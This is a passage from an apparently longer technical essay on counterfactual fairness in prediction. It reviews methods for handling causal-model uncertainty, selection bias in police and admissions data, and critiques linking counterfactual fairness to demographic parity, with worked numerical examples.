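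In the two-model example, let the prediction be ½ + s/2 when X = 1 and ½ − s/2 when X = 0, so s is the gap between the two predictions. The squared error is (1 − s)²/4. This predictor incurs no penalty under the constant model, but under the flipping model it incurs a penalty of λ(s − ε) once s exceeds ε. With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.25, training stops at s = 0.5, which exceeds the allowed unfairness of 0.2. Raising λ to 0.4 brings s down to 0.2. The error is then 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a constant prediction of ½.

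Averaging the two models' fair predictors, X and "X equals A", would not produce a predictor that is fair under either model. When A changes, exactly one of the two predictors flips, so the average changes by ½. Russell and colleagues reject averaging for this reason, and add that a regulator may want to limit the worst violation under any plausible model.

The reoffending experiment used two causal models with the same latent variables, juvenile criminality and adult criminality, but different arrows between the recorded features. It included only Black and white defendants, and used the smallest λ for which the fairness condition held for at least 95% of people under both causal models. With a small δ, both logistic regression and a neural network were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and they approached the accuracy of unrestricted models as ε grew. With δ = 0.5, logistic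 regression matched the neural network once ε reached about 0.13. These settings are a weak standard of fairness, because they let a prediction change by more than 0.13 with a probability of up to one half.

They also combined the latent-knowledge and residual models of the law school data. The error rose steadily as they lowered ε, so the method lets a designer trade accuracy for fairness.

The method moves the fairness constraint from the inputs to the loss function. The predictor can use every column, including race and prior offenses, and only the penalty discourages unfair use of them. Unlike a predictor with restricted inputs, it needs a new check after each round of training, and the check covers only people in the data. Russell and colleagues allowed the fairness condition to fail for up to 5% of those people.

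The method needs counterfactuals only during training, so a court could score a new defendant without inferring any background variables. The designer also no longer has to choose a single causal model, although the penalty gives no protection if the true model is not on the list.

### Hidden common causes

Another response is to keep one model and measure how much harm a particular mistake in it would do. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) does this for the residual method. Its law school model has arrows from race to college grades and LSAT scores, and from grades to LSAT scores. The paper tests the model's assumption that the two error terms are independent, which would be false if something unrecorded raised both grades and LSAT scores.

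1. Fit the model with independent errors, and train a predictor on its residuals.
2. Choose a correlation p between the errors, and fit a rival model with that correlation.
3. Use the rival model to generate each student's scores under another race.
4. Calculate residuals from those scores with the original model, and see how much the prediction changes.

The average squared change measures unfairness. The designer cannot determine p from any data, so they repeat the test for a range of values and ask an expert which ones are plausible. For three or more features, an algorithm searches for the set of correlations below a chosen limit that produces the most unfairness.

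In the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, changed only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Its highest value was still below the unfairness of two predictors with no fairness constraint. The result was similar in a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where the task was to predict health from people's satisfaction with their job, manager and organization, with race as the protected attribute.

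The comparison with the unconstrained predictors is weaker than it looks because Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far those predictors' predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much each prediction changes when race changes. A predictor could score badly just by being more accurate.

It is also unclear how much of the unfairness came from the hidden cause. Suppose that grades equal A + e, and LSAT scores equal grades + d, where e and d have equal variance and a correlation of ½. Regression then attributes part of d to grades, and estimates the LSAT equation as 1.5 × grades − 0.5 × A. A student with A = 1, e = 2 and d = 2 has grades of 3 and an LSAT score of 5, so the residual is 5 − (4.5 − 0.5) = 1. With A = 0, the same student would have grades of 2 and an LSAT score of 4, and the residual would again be 4 − 3 = 1. The residuals are therefore fair inputs, even though the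 estimated equation is wrong.

So the unfairness in the experiment may have come largely from other features of the fitted models, such as the penalty that shrinks their coefficients. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect a slight misfit at small values of p and numerical instability at large ones.

A more dangerous mistake is to assume that the background variables are independent of A when they aren't. Let X = A + U, and suppose U is on average half a point higher in the group with A = 1, for reasons other than A. Regression then estimates the effect of A as 1.5 instead of 1. The residual X − 1.5A changes by half a point whenever a person's A changes, so a predictor that uses it is unfair.

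### Bounds on what the data leave open

Some researchers calculate the range of effects across all models that fit the data, instead of choosing one set of equations. *PC-Fairness* does this for variables with a limited number of values. If X and A are each 0 or 1, there are only four types of people: those whose X is 0 regardless of A, 1 regardless of A, equal to A, or the opposite of A. The data limit the share of people in each type but don't fully determine it.

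Suppose that A is independent of type, and that X = 1 for 20% of people with A = 0 and 30% of people with A = 1. The share of people whose X would change with A could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, compared with 0% to 100% in the flipping example. For larger graphs, the method finds the extremes by linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a sum under linear constraints.

In one simulated group, changing the protected attribute would have changed the rate of positive decisions by −0.056. An earlier method bounded this effect between −0.438 and −0.021, and *PC-Fairness* narrowed the range to between −0.078 and −0.021. Because the narrower range lies within the tolerance of 0.1, the decisions could be judged fair to that group.

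The bounds were much less useful in a simulation with a hidden common cause. Every group's interval was exactly one unit wide, and one ran from −0.455 to 0.545. An analyst could get the same intervals without causal reasoning, because the actual rate of positive decisions is known and the counterfactual rate must lie between 0 and 1. The true effects therefore had to fall inside these intervals, but the paper counts this as validation.

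The calculation also grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause gives four types of people. Three such causes give 256 types, and five give more than four billion.

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, use bounds to build a classifier. They prove that if a profile includes anything that A affects and the classifier uses, the data cannot determine the counterfactual decision rate for people with that profile without the structural equations. An individual's full record usually includes such a variable. Their method randomly changes some of an ordinary classifier's decisions, choosing the probabilities so that even the worst case within the bounds stays within a tolerance of 0.05.

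On simulated data, the resulting classifier was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 56.6% for one that used only non-descendants of A. The unrestricted logistic regression it started from was right 60.4% of the time. The correction could improve on that because it can treat each combination of features separately instead of fitting them all with one simple formula, so the gain is not evidence that fairness improved accuracy.

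The same experiment tested the residual method on binary variables. With logistic regression, changing A would have reversed the decision for everyone in one group. A cannot shift everyone's feature by the same amount when the feature is either 0 or 1.

The *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) extends earlier work on bounds to other counterfactual measures of fairness for categorical data. According to the paper, the bounds should usually become wider, and so less informative, as the analyst makes fewer assumptions and considers more models.

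### Learning part of the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms infer the graph from patterns of dependence in the data, but can usually recover only part of it. If A, B and C form a chain, for example, these patterns are the same whether the arrows run from A through B to C or from C through B to A. The algorithm therefore returns a graph in which some links have no direction.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, show how to choose inputs when the causal graph is only partially known. A feature is a definite non-descendant of the protected attribute A if it is a non-descendant in every graph that fits, and a possible descendant if it is a descendant in some and not in others. A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever of these graphs is true. Adding the possible descendants improves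 accuracy but removes this guarantee of fairness.

They tested both options on 100 random graphs with ten variables each. Unfairness is the average change in a prediction when A changes.

| Inputs | Unfairness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| Everything except A | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Non-descendants in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 |
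| Definite non-descendants only | 0 | 1.137 |

Excluding descendants of A to make the predictor exactly fair raised its error from 0.621 to 1.065. Not knowing the graph raised it much less, from 1.065 to 1.137.

Zuo and colleagues prove that if nothing else in the graph causes A, every other variable is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of A, so the designer can choose the same inputs as someone who knew the whole graph. They applied this to the mathematics grades of 395 Portuguese pupils, with sex as the protected attribute. The algorithm identified study time, going out and alcohol consumption as effects of sex, and dropping these features raised the typical error only from 3.49 to 3.51.

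On the same school data, Kim and Kim's error roughly doubled, but their unrestricted model could use earlier grades, an informative input that they had to drop under their causal graph. Zuo and colleagues had averaged all the grades into the outcome, so even their unrestricted model had no grades as inputs.

An auditor can also use the whole collection of plausible graphs. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) ran a discovery algorithm on 100 resampled versions of the Broward County data. This produced 1,061 graphs, counting repeats, and 352 when they ruled out arrows into race, age and sex. They fitted linear equations to each graph, generated counterfactual defendants, and gave them to three classifiers that did not use race.

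Under the restricted graphs, many white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black. The average share was 26.5% for logistic regression, 28.8% for a method that combines many small decision trees, and 42.2% for a random forest. For logistic regression, the share was between 24.5% and 29.1% in 95% of the graphs.

The narrow range reflects only disagreement among the graphs, which all assume linear equations and no hidden common causes, so the estimate could still be off by more than a few points. Valério and colleagues also ran a simulation in which different starting assumptions led to fairly confident but opposite conclusions from the same data. When they required A to come before both features, changing A from 0 to 1 reversed about 58% of logistic regression's negative predictions (interval 50% to 67%). When they instead prohibited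 an arrow from A to one of the features, the share was 0.4% (interval 0% to 7%).

### A network that needs no graph

*FairPFN* needs no causal information from the user except which column is the protected attribute. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that its developers trained on about 1.5 million artificial causal models. Each model generates a dataset in which a yes-or-no protected attribute A affects the features and the outcome. The developers then remove all arrows out of A in each model and generate the outcomes again. They train the network to predict these new outcomes using the original data as input.

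A user gives the finished network a real dataset, and it returns predictions without further training. In effect, it averages over the causal models that could have produced the data:

$$p(y_f \mid x, D) \propto \int p(y_f \mid x, \phi)\, p(D \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)\, d\phi.$$

Here D is the dataset, φ is a causal model, and y<sub>f</sub> is the outcome without the influence of A. The term p(D | φ) gives more weight to models that fit the data well. The term p(φ) is how common each model was in training.

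On 600 simulated datasets, *FairPFN* achieved one of the best combinations of fairness and accuracy in 40% of cases. Some of the methods it was compared with were given the true causal quantities. On the law school data, changing a student's race altered the predicted probability by less than 0.05 for every student. On the Adult income data, the largest change was below 0.2. The developers calculated these counterfactuals from assumed causal graphs.

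The results were less reliable for datasets with fewer than 250 people. The network also removes the influence of only one attribute at a time. In the law school data, it reduced the effect of race, but its predictions depended more on sex than those of an unrestricted model.

The network still relies on causal assumptions, which are now in the term p(φ). The flipping and constant models produce identical data, so the network has to return the same predictions for both. How often something like flipping occurred in the artificial data determines whether those predictions treat X as a fair input. As Russell and colleagues pointed out, averaging over models can also produce a result that is unfair under every model in the average. Critics would also find 1.5 million random graphs much harder to dispute than a single graph drawn by a designer.

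*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) studies whether causal pretraining improves fairness even without a fairness objective. It examines TabPFN, a general-purpose network that also learns from artificial causal models. The paper suggests that this training could make a network rely less on spurious correlations with a protected attribute A. That might help when A is only correlated with the outcome. But TabPFN learns to predict outcomes as recorded, so if A affects them, modeling the causes better could make it reproduce the unfair effect more accurately.

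### Stop-and-frisk and selective records

All of these methods assume that the people in the data are representative, or at least that their selection did not depend on A. Police records seldom meet this condition. Kusner and colleagues applied their latent-variable approach to the New York Police Department's stop-and-frisk records for men stopped in 2014. In their model, race and a single background variable, "criminality", determine what happened during the stop, such as a search or an arrest. Criminality represents whatever else about the man the police responded to, and the model treats it as independent of race. They offered the model only as an illustration and did not claim that it had a solid theoretical basis.

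The records include only people whom the police decided to stop. Loftus and colleagues describe two explanations for a racial difference in how often police find drugs during these stops. Race might affect drug possession, perhaps through economic status, while the stops are unbiased. Or race might have no effect on possession, but officers might decide whom to stop based on race and an unrecorded factor related to drugs.

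For example, take two groups of 1,000 men, one with A = 0 and the other with A = 1. In each group, 500 men show some sign that officers notice, and 100 of those 500 carry drugs. No one else carries drugs. Officers stop only the men who show the sign in the A = 0 group, but they stop every man in the A = 1 group.

| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Carrying drugs | 100 | 100 |
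| Stopped | 500 | 1,000 |
| Drugs found | 100 | 100 |
| Share of stops that find drugs | 20% | 10% |

Recorded rates of drug possession can differ by a factor of two between racial groups even in a city where race has no effect on carrying drugs. Random stops in a city where race does affect possession could produce the same two rates. A different pattern of stops could reverse the difference, making the group that officers target look more criminal.

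The sign is independent of race among all 2,000 men, but not among those stopped. All stopped men with A = 0 show it, compared with half of those with A = 1. A model that makes its background variable independent of race within the records therefore attributes the whole difference in rates to race. If the records contain no other information, the fair prediction under that model is the overall rate of 13.3% for everyone. This overstates the risk for stopped men with A = 1, whom officers stop even without a sign of drugs.

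Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic make this a general objection in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*. Models in the fairness literature usually assume that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute, as random assignment would ensure in a trial. Nobody assigns race or sex at random to the people in a dataset, so Fawkes and colleagues think the assumption will usually be false. There is a specific reason to reject it if people entered the data partly because of something the attribute affects.

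This objection is stronger than the point about flipping, because selection is known to affect arrest records, court records and university admissions, while the flipping model is possible but far-fetched. Loftus and colleagues propose adding a variable for selection to the causal graph, which would make the designer state how people came to be in the data. That would prevent the mistake in the example if the designer knew how officers chose whom to stop. But Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that if race affects both drug possession and the stops, standard statistical adjustments cannot separate the two effects.

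### Whether to protect the causes of a protected attribute

Several of the methods above work best, or only, if nothing in the graph causes A. Zuo and colleagues justify this assumption by citing Kusner and colleagues, who advise protecting the causes of a protected attribute as well. In their example, religion is protected, so place of origin should be too, because it affects religion. If the designer keeps adding causes, the protected set ends up with no causes outside it, which researchers call ancestral closure.

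Suppose that a predictor uses people's region of origin to estimate their chance of reoffending. It predicts 30% for people from region 1 and 10% for people from region 0. The regions have equal populations, and 80% of people from region 1 belong to a certain religion, compared with 20% of people from region 0. The average prediction is then 26% for members of the religion and 14% for everyone else. But changing a person's religion would not change where they came from, so the predictor is counterfactually fair with respect to religion.

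Silva treats ancestral closure as advice, not as part of the definition of counterfactual fairness, so the protected attributes need not include their causes. If the definition required closure, this predictor would fail it. As it stands, the predictor satisfies counterfactual fairness but not demographic parity, which makes it a counterexample to the claim that the two are equivalent.

Loftus and colleagues had taken the same position in 2018. If a variable causes both A and the prediction, they do not count the resulting association as an effect of A. In their view, anyone who considers the association unfair should protect that variable itself. Other researchers call the association "spurious" discrimination. The designer must then decide whether a difference by region is acceptable, which depends on why region predicts reoffending. If police patrol some immigrant neighborhoods more heavily,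 for example, the case for protecting region is strong.

The choice also limits which tools the designer can use. If the designer protects religion but not region, something in the graph causes A. Zuo and colleagues' method still works there, but it may leave some features classed only as possible descendants of A. *FairPFN* was trained only on causal models in which nothing causes A, and its developers found that it behaves like an ordinary classifier when something does.

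## University admissions: group equality and the decisions that follow

A prediction affects applicants only through how the university uses it to rank them, compare groups and fill a limited number of places. Critics doubt that counterfactual fairness helps with any of these tasks. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it adds almost nothing to demographic parity, which requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group. If they are right, a designer could drop the causal model and equalize the distributions directly.

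### From counterfactual fairness to parity

Half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument is a theorem that a counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity. They assume that the background variables U are independent of the protected attribute A. Counterfactual fairness means that the predictions for people with A = 0 would have had the same distribution if those people had all had A = 1. Since U has the same distribution in both groups, those people would then have been statistically identical to the people who actually have A = 1. The two groups' actual predictions therefore have the same distribution.

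*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for the Berkeley example, assuming no hidden common causes. Under that assumption, Berkeley's unequal admission rates did not meet the original definition, even if every department treated men and women alike.

Kusner and colleagues had already given a more careful version in the supplement to their 2017 paper. Their lemma also assumes that U is independent of A, and it adds two conditions. The record must determine every background variable the predictor uses, and any recorded features the predictor uses must be independent of A given those background variables.

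The first condition matters because a school that is unsure of U predicts an average. In the earlier example, where only students with A = 0 are allowed to take a test, the school predicts 0 or 1 for each of them and ½ for everyone else. The two groups have the same average prediction but different distributions of predictions.

The second condition fails when a predictor uses region of origin and the protected attribute is religion, because region is correlated with religion but is not a descendant of it. Path-specific fairness doesn't imply parity either. In the two-department example where both departments discriminate, the corrected prediction is 55% for applicants to department E and 15% for applicants to H. Because a larger share of men than women apply to E, the average prediction is 39% for men and 30% for women.

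### The disabled applicant

U can also depend on A among applicants, even if the two are independent in the population. The disabled law school applicant in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* is an example. Suppose that without the disability, equal numbers of people would score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a test. The disability lowers scores by 20 points, and only people who score at least 60 apply.

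| | Not disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' scores | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 60, 70 |
| Their scores without the disability | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 80, 90 |
| Average without the disability | 75 | 85 |
| Average after a correction estimated from applicants | 75 | 75 |

A predictor equal to the score each applicant would have received without a disability is counterfactually fair, yet its average is 10 points higher for disabled applicants than for others. Parity would remove this advantage, which the disabled applicants earned. A regression fitted to the applicants also removes it. Because disabled applicants average 65 and the others average 75, the regression estimates that disability lowers scores by 10 points, and so it adds back only 10 of the 20 points that disabled applicants lost.

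Fawkes and colleagues prove more generally that if A is as good as randomly assigned in the whole population, truly fair predictors are guaranteed to satisfy parity among the selected people only when A is also as good as randomly assigned among them. They also prove that a predictor built on the usual kind of model, with independent background variables and no causes of A, satisfies parity on the data the model fits, even if the model is wrong. In their view, designers who use such models hoping for counterfactual fairness often get only demographic parity.

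Silva replied that a disabled applicant would still get at least as high a prediction as a non-disabled applicant with the same score. This holds here even for the poorly fitted model, which corrects a disabled applicant's score from 70 to 80, although the applicant would have scored 90. The definition can therefore account for exceptional people, as Silva's reply shows, but in the original example a model fitted to applicants may capture only part of what makes them exceptional.

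### From parity to counterfactual fairness

Rosenblatt and Witter also argue that any predictor satisfying parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. They take such a predictor, call its output the background variable, and define a new predictor that returns this variable unchanged. Parity makes the output independent of A, and the new predictor doesn't use A in any other way.

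The construction would certify a policy as counterfactually fair even if the university admitted the strongest half of its male applicants and the weakest half of its female applicants, because the admission rates would be equal. According to Silva, the mistake is treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. A background variable must be something about the person that would have been the same under another value of A, and calling a number U does not give it that property.

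Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a parity predictor can fail counterfactual fairness when someone else specifies the causal model. Their theorem applies when the designer may choose the model afterward. But a causal model is meant to describe how the data arose, and a designer who is free to pick any model can call almost anything fair.

Silva's counterexample uses a more sensible predictor. Let X₀ and X₁ be the scores that a person would have under A = 0 and A = 1. They are jointly normal, with correlation ρ, and independent of A. The university standardizes each applicant's score within their own group:

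$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A},$$

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Predictions then have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, so parity holds.

If an applicant has a prediction of 1.5, their prediction in the other group would have been normally distributed with mean 1.5ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The last column of the table assumes that the university admits everyone with a prediction above 1.

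| Correlation ρ | Expected prediction in the other group | Standard deviation | Chance of admission in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 16% |

The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, meaning that everyone would hold the same rank in either group. Even experimental data cannot determine ρ, because nobody has a score under both values of A.

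Under strong causal assumptions, parity can imply counterfactual fairness. If X = A + U and the predictor is a linear function of X and A, Silva shows that parity allows only functions of X − A, which equals U. This result depends mostly on the assumption about X, which sets ρ to 1. Even under that assumption, a nonlinear predictor can satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, if U is symmetric around zero, a predictor that outputs U for one group and −U for the other satisfies parity but reverses one group's ranking.

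Under the lemma's conditions, a predictor that meets the original definition of counterfactual fairness also satisfies parity, but the converse is false in general. Parity is still useful as a check. If the conditions hold and the groups' predictions differ, the predictor is not counterfactually fair, and a designer who is sure that it uses only U should suspect the causal model. Parity can also be part of a method, as in the optimal transport method, which equalizes predictions only among people with the same inferred ability.

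### Ranking students within a group

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on the law school data. Two of them are simple adjustments to an unrestricted linear regression. One rescales each group's predictions to the overall mean and standard deviation. The other takes each student's percentile within their group and assigns the prediction at that percentile in the whole population. The table's p-value comes from a test for differences between four groups defined by race and sex, so a very small value is strong evidence against parity.

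| Method | Typical error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted regression | 0.881 | below 10⁻¹⁷⁸ |
| Race and sex left out | 0.933 | below 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| Latent knowledge | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Residuals | 0.908 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| Rescaling within groups | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Matching percentiles | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the simple adjustments outperform the methods from the 2017 paper. The adjustments are clearly more accurate than the latent knowledge method. The residual method has a lower error than either adjustment but fails the parity test, possibly because regression on race and sex equalizes the groups' average residuals but not the spread and shape of their distributions.

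They then drew 40 Black men at random and ranked them by each method's predictions. The two adjustments necessarily kept the unrestricted model's order, but the orders under the other three methods were highly unstable. Rosenblatt and Witter regard this instability as a defect. They propose that a fair algorithm should preserve the order within each group, so that a student who does better than another under the same unfair conditions stays ahead once the unfairness is gone.

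The residual method's instability is puzzling. In an ordinary linear regression fitted to the same students, the unrestricted prediction equals the residual method's prediction plus a term that depends only on race and sex. That term is the same for all Black men, so the two methods should rank them identically. The change in ranking probably comes from how the experiment fitted the models, so we can learn little from it about counterfactual fairness. Silva also finds the experiment's version of this method hard to understand. In Silva's plots of 40 students, even ordinary regression ranked the students quite differently from their true first-year grades.

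The proposed principle of preserving the order within a group is also doubtful. Suppose that two women have grade averages of 3.4 and 3.3, and that a biased placement test lowered the second woman's average by 0.3 points but didn't affect the first woman's. Without the bias, the second woman would have ranked higher. Preserving the order is right only when the protected attribute doesn't affect some members of a group so much more than others that their order changes.

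Rosenblatt and Witter give a case where counterfactual fairness conflicts with their principle. Their example predicts 1 only for short people who are charming and tall people who are not. Charm is unobserved and has a probability of one half, so each person's prediction has the same distribution at either height. But changing a person's height while holding their charm fixed always reverses the prediction. The example passes the 2017 definition only because that definition compares distributions, and it would fail the stricter version that compares predictions at each value of U.

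### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Other critics accept that counterfactual fairness is distinctive but object to its consequences. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study a college that sees each applicant's race and test score and can admit only a fixed share of applicants. A policy gives every record a probability of admission. The stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants of the same race, but they may weight racial diversity differently.

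For such stakeholders, an efficient policy sets a cut-off for each group and admits everyone above it. The cut-offs can differ, depending on how much the stakeholders value diversity. Causal definitions of fairness usually impose more conditions than there are cut-offs to adjust. They could all hold by coincidence, but a slight change in the population would break them. Nilforoshan and colleagues therefore prove that for almost every population, any policy that meets the fairness constraint is worse for all these stakeholders than some other feasible policy. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, as when we say that a dart almost never hits the exact center of a board.

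For path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness as a special case, the theorem has three main conditions:

- Every group includes some applicants worth admitting.
- The fairness condition compares applicants within at least two categories, out of a finite number, that occur in every group.
- The values of admitting a person under each race have a joint probability density, so knowing one never fixes the other.

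A second theorem, with a more drastic conclusion, assumes that records take finitely many values and that the policy must be fair given the full record. Let Z be the part of the record that race does not affect. Suppose each person, had their race been different, would have had some chance of having any other record with the same Z. Then a fair policy can depend only on Z. When the record contains only race and test score, Z is empty, so everyone must have the same chance of admission.

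When every score is possible, a fair policy must give every applicant the same chance of admission. If the highest chance for any record is 70%, fairness requires that an applicant with that record also have an average chance of 70% in the other group. Since no record has a higher chance, the average can be 70% only if every record in the other group has a 70% chance. Anyone in the first group could have had one of those records, so their chance must be 70% too. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on it, a fair policy could use age alone.

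### One term in the simulation

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the results with 100,000 simulated applicants, a third of them in a disadvantaged group, and places for half. Educational opportunity E averages 1 point lower in that group. Academic preparation M equals E plus noise, and the test score is

$$T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7\varepsilon.$$

Preparation determines an applicant's chance of graduating. Under either counterfactual fairness or a path-specific version, the best permitted policy is a lottery that admits each applicant with probability ½. The other causal definitions tested also led to policies that were worse than some alternative on both diversity and graduation.

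The lottery is a bad policy because the college could graduate more students with the same racial mix by admitting the highest-scoring half of each group. By a rough calculation from the equations, about 38,000 of the 50,000 admitted students would then graduate, compared with about 31,000 under the lottery. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off slightly would increase diversity as well.

But the definition rules out this alternative only because of the small term EM. Without EM, a change of race would shift everyone's test score by exactly 8 points, and cut-offs 8 points apart would be perfectly fair. EM raises the average shift to 9 points and makes it vary, typically by about 2. Admitting the top half of each group would then give about 97% of applicants the same decision whatever their race. The definition rules out this policy because of the other 3%, although it allows a lottery.

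Nilforoshan and colleagues mention the exception for constant shifts but consider it unrealistic because race probably affects test scores in complicated ways, which seems right. Their theorems don't apply to the red car or to the residual method for law school grades. In both, the record determines the counterfactual exactly, and the first theorem's density condition excludes such models. The results are therefore strongest against exact fairness when the counterfactual is uncertain, which is a good reason to prefer the approximate version that allows small changes in a prediction.

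The phrase "every stakeholder" does not cover people who think it wrong in itself for race to change an applicant's chances and would accept fewer graduates to avoid it. Counterfactual fairness appeals mainly to people with that view. The theorems show that the sacrifice can be very large, but not that these people have misjudged their own interests.

### Fair predictions and fair decisions

Silva argues that critics mistake the purpose of counterfactual fairness. The 2017 definition was designed to select the information that may go into a prediction, not to allocate limited places. A university can predict each applicant's first-year grades separately, but its admission decisions affect one another because each person admitted uses up a place. After making the predictions, the university can apply a fixed rule that also takes account of other aims, such as a minimum intake from poorer backgrounds.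 Silva thinks anyone who expects the definition by itself to deliver the best allocation has "seriously misunderstood it."

Nilforoshan and colleagues openly apply the definition of counterfactual fairness to decisions. They note that the literature is sometimes ambiguous about whether it applies to decisions or predictions, and Silva concedes that the abstract of the 2017 paper used the two words interchangeably.

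The distinction between predictions and decisions answers the objection from the first theorem fairly well. If only the prediction has to be counterfactually fair, the university can combine it with group targets and reach a policy that its stakeholders prefer. The final decision may then depend on race, but the university uses race openly and states its reason.

Silva's distinction moves the problem to an earlier stage but does not answer the second theorem. The proof uses only averages, so it works equally well with a predicted grade in place of an admission probability. If the record contains only race and a test score, and the same conditions hold, a prediction computed from the record is exactly fair only if it is the same for everyone. A predictor that used U would avoid this constraint, but the university has only the record. Averaging over the possible values of U gives a useful number,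 but that number generally fails the exact definition, as the example of the students who could not take the test showed.

Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest instead using causal reasoning to estimate what each policy would lead to, then choosing the one with the best expected results, counting diversity as one of the benefits. This avoids the lottery, but somebody has to decide how much diversity is worth, and the university has to predict the effects of policies it has never tried. Silva also directs readers to separate work on decisions, including *Making Decisions That Reduce Discriminatory Impact*, which Kusner, Russell and colleagues published in 2019.

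### Who bears the risk after a fair decision

A reviewer of the 2017 paper asked what happens if discrimination continues after a fair decision. Silva considers this a better objection than the technical ones. An applicant whose grades suffered from unequal treatment may face the same treatment at university. A fair prediction accounts for what the applicant would have achieved under other conditions, but the applicant still has to study under the actual ones. A less demanding program might serve this person better.

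Silva gives a similar example about business loans. Suppose an owner would repay with probability 80% in a community without prejudice, but with probability 60% where customers avoid the business because of the owner's ethnicity. With two groups of equal size, the best fair prediction is 70%. A bank that requires a repayment probability above 65% would refuse the loan on the ordinary prediction of 60% and grant it on the fair one, although the owner's actual risk of default is still 40%.

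Silva answers that people at a disadvantage are not certain to fail, and that refusing them for their own protection assumes they must bear the consequences alone if they do, when institutions could share them. Governments or charities could fund part of the risk, tax incentives could encourage banks to lend, and universities could offer struggling students a quick transfer to a program that suits them better. A lender could also use the ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by the fair prediction.

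In the loan example, if a fund covered a quarter of the bank's losses from such defaults, the bank would be no worse off than if these borrowers had defaulted at the 30% rate implied by the fair prediction. The borrower could still end up in debt, and so needs separate protection. Without such support, a fair prediction can shift risk onto the people it was supposed to help. Silva is right that this is more a social problem than a statistical one, but a lender should settle who pays before using the prediction.

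Kusner and colleagues hope that fair decisions will also weaken discrimination. For example, more loans to women could lead to more successful women-owned businesses, which could gradually change how customers behave. They present this as a belief about the long run and call for causal models to test it. But a series of visible failures could instead strengthen the prejudice.

### Decisions that repeat every week

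Some systems make a series of decisions about the same person, and each decision can change the information available for the next. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends counterfactual fairness to this setting. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose actions that lead to high rewards over time. The policy is fair if, at every step, the probability of each action would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different, with past actions and background variables unchanged.

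The motivating case is PowerED, a study of patients at risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, a system chose between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a call from a counselor, based partly on the pain that patients reported. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, perhaps for cultural reasons, so a system that ignored ethnicity could still give them fewer calls from counselors.

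Zhang and colleagues estimate what each patient would have reported under every value of the attribute, and give the policy all of these reports. They also replace each reward with its average across those values. To estimate the counterfactual reports, they assume that a patient's percentile among people with the same history would be the same in the other group. This is more flexible than a constant shift, but it is still the assumption that ρ = 1 in Silva's counterexample, applied each week.

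They tested the method on data from 207 patients. The table shows how often the chosen action would differ if the attribute changed.

| Method | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All information | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Attribute left out | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Earlier method with additive noise | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| Matching percentiles | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

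Leaving out the attribute removed most of the measured unfairness. Percentile matching removed more for education, ethnicity and age, but slightly less for sex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex had little effect on reported pain, so the errors in estimating counterfactuals outweighed the benefit of matching. They calculated all these figures from their own estimated counterfactuals, which gives their method an advantage.

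The study can't show how much benefit patients lose when a policy is constrained to be fair, because the differences in reward were smaller than the usual variation between runs. Choosing calls at random earned a total reward of about 57.0, compared with 57.2 to 57.5 for the trained policies. In simulations, where the researchers knew the true counterfactuals, the method became fairer with more data and earned less reward than policies with no fairness constraint.

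### Reading race or sex at prediction time

A university or lender using U usually has to compute it from A, as the insurer did with the red cars. The method therefore requires each applicant's race or sex when making a prediction, and anti-discrimination law often forbids using that information.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court still allowed universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, provided that the university connects this to the individual's character or abilities. Computing U instead means estimating an average effect of race and applying it to everyone in a group, so two applicants with identical grades can get different predictions solely because they differ in race.

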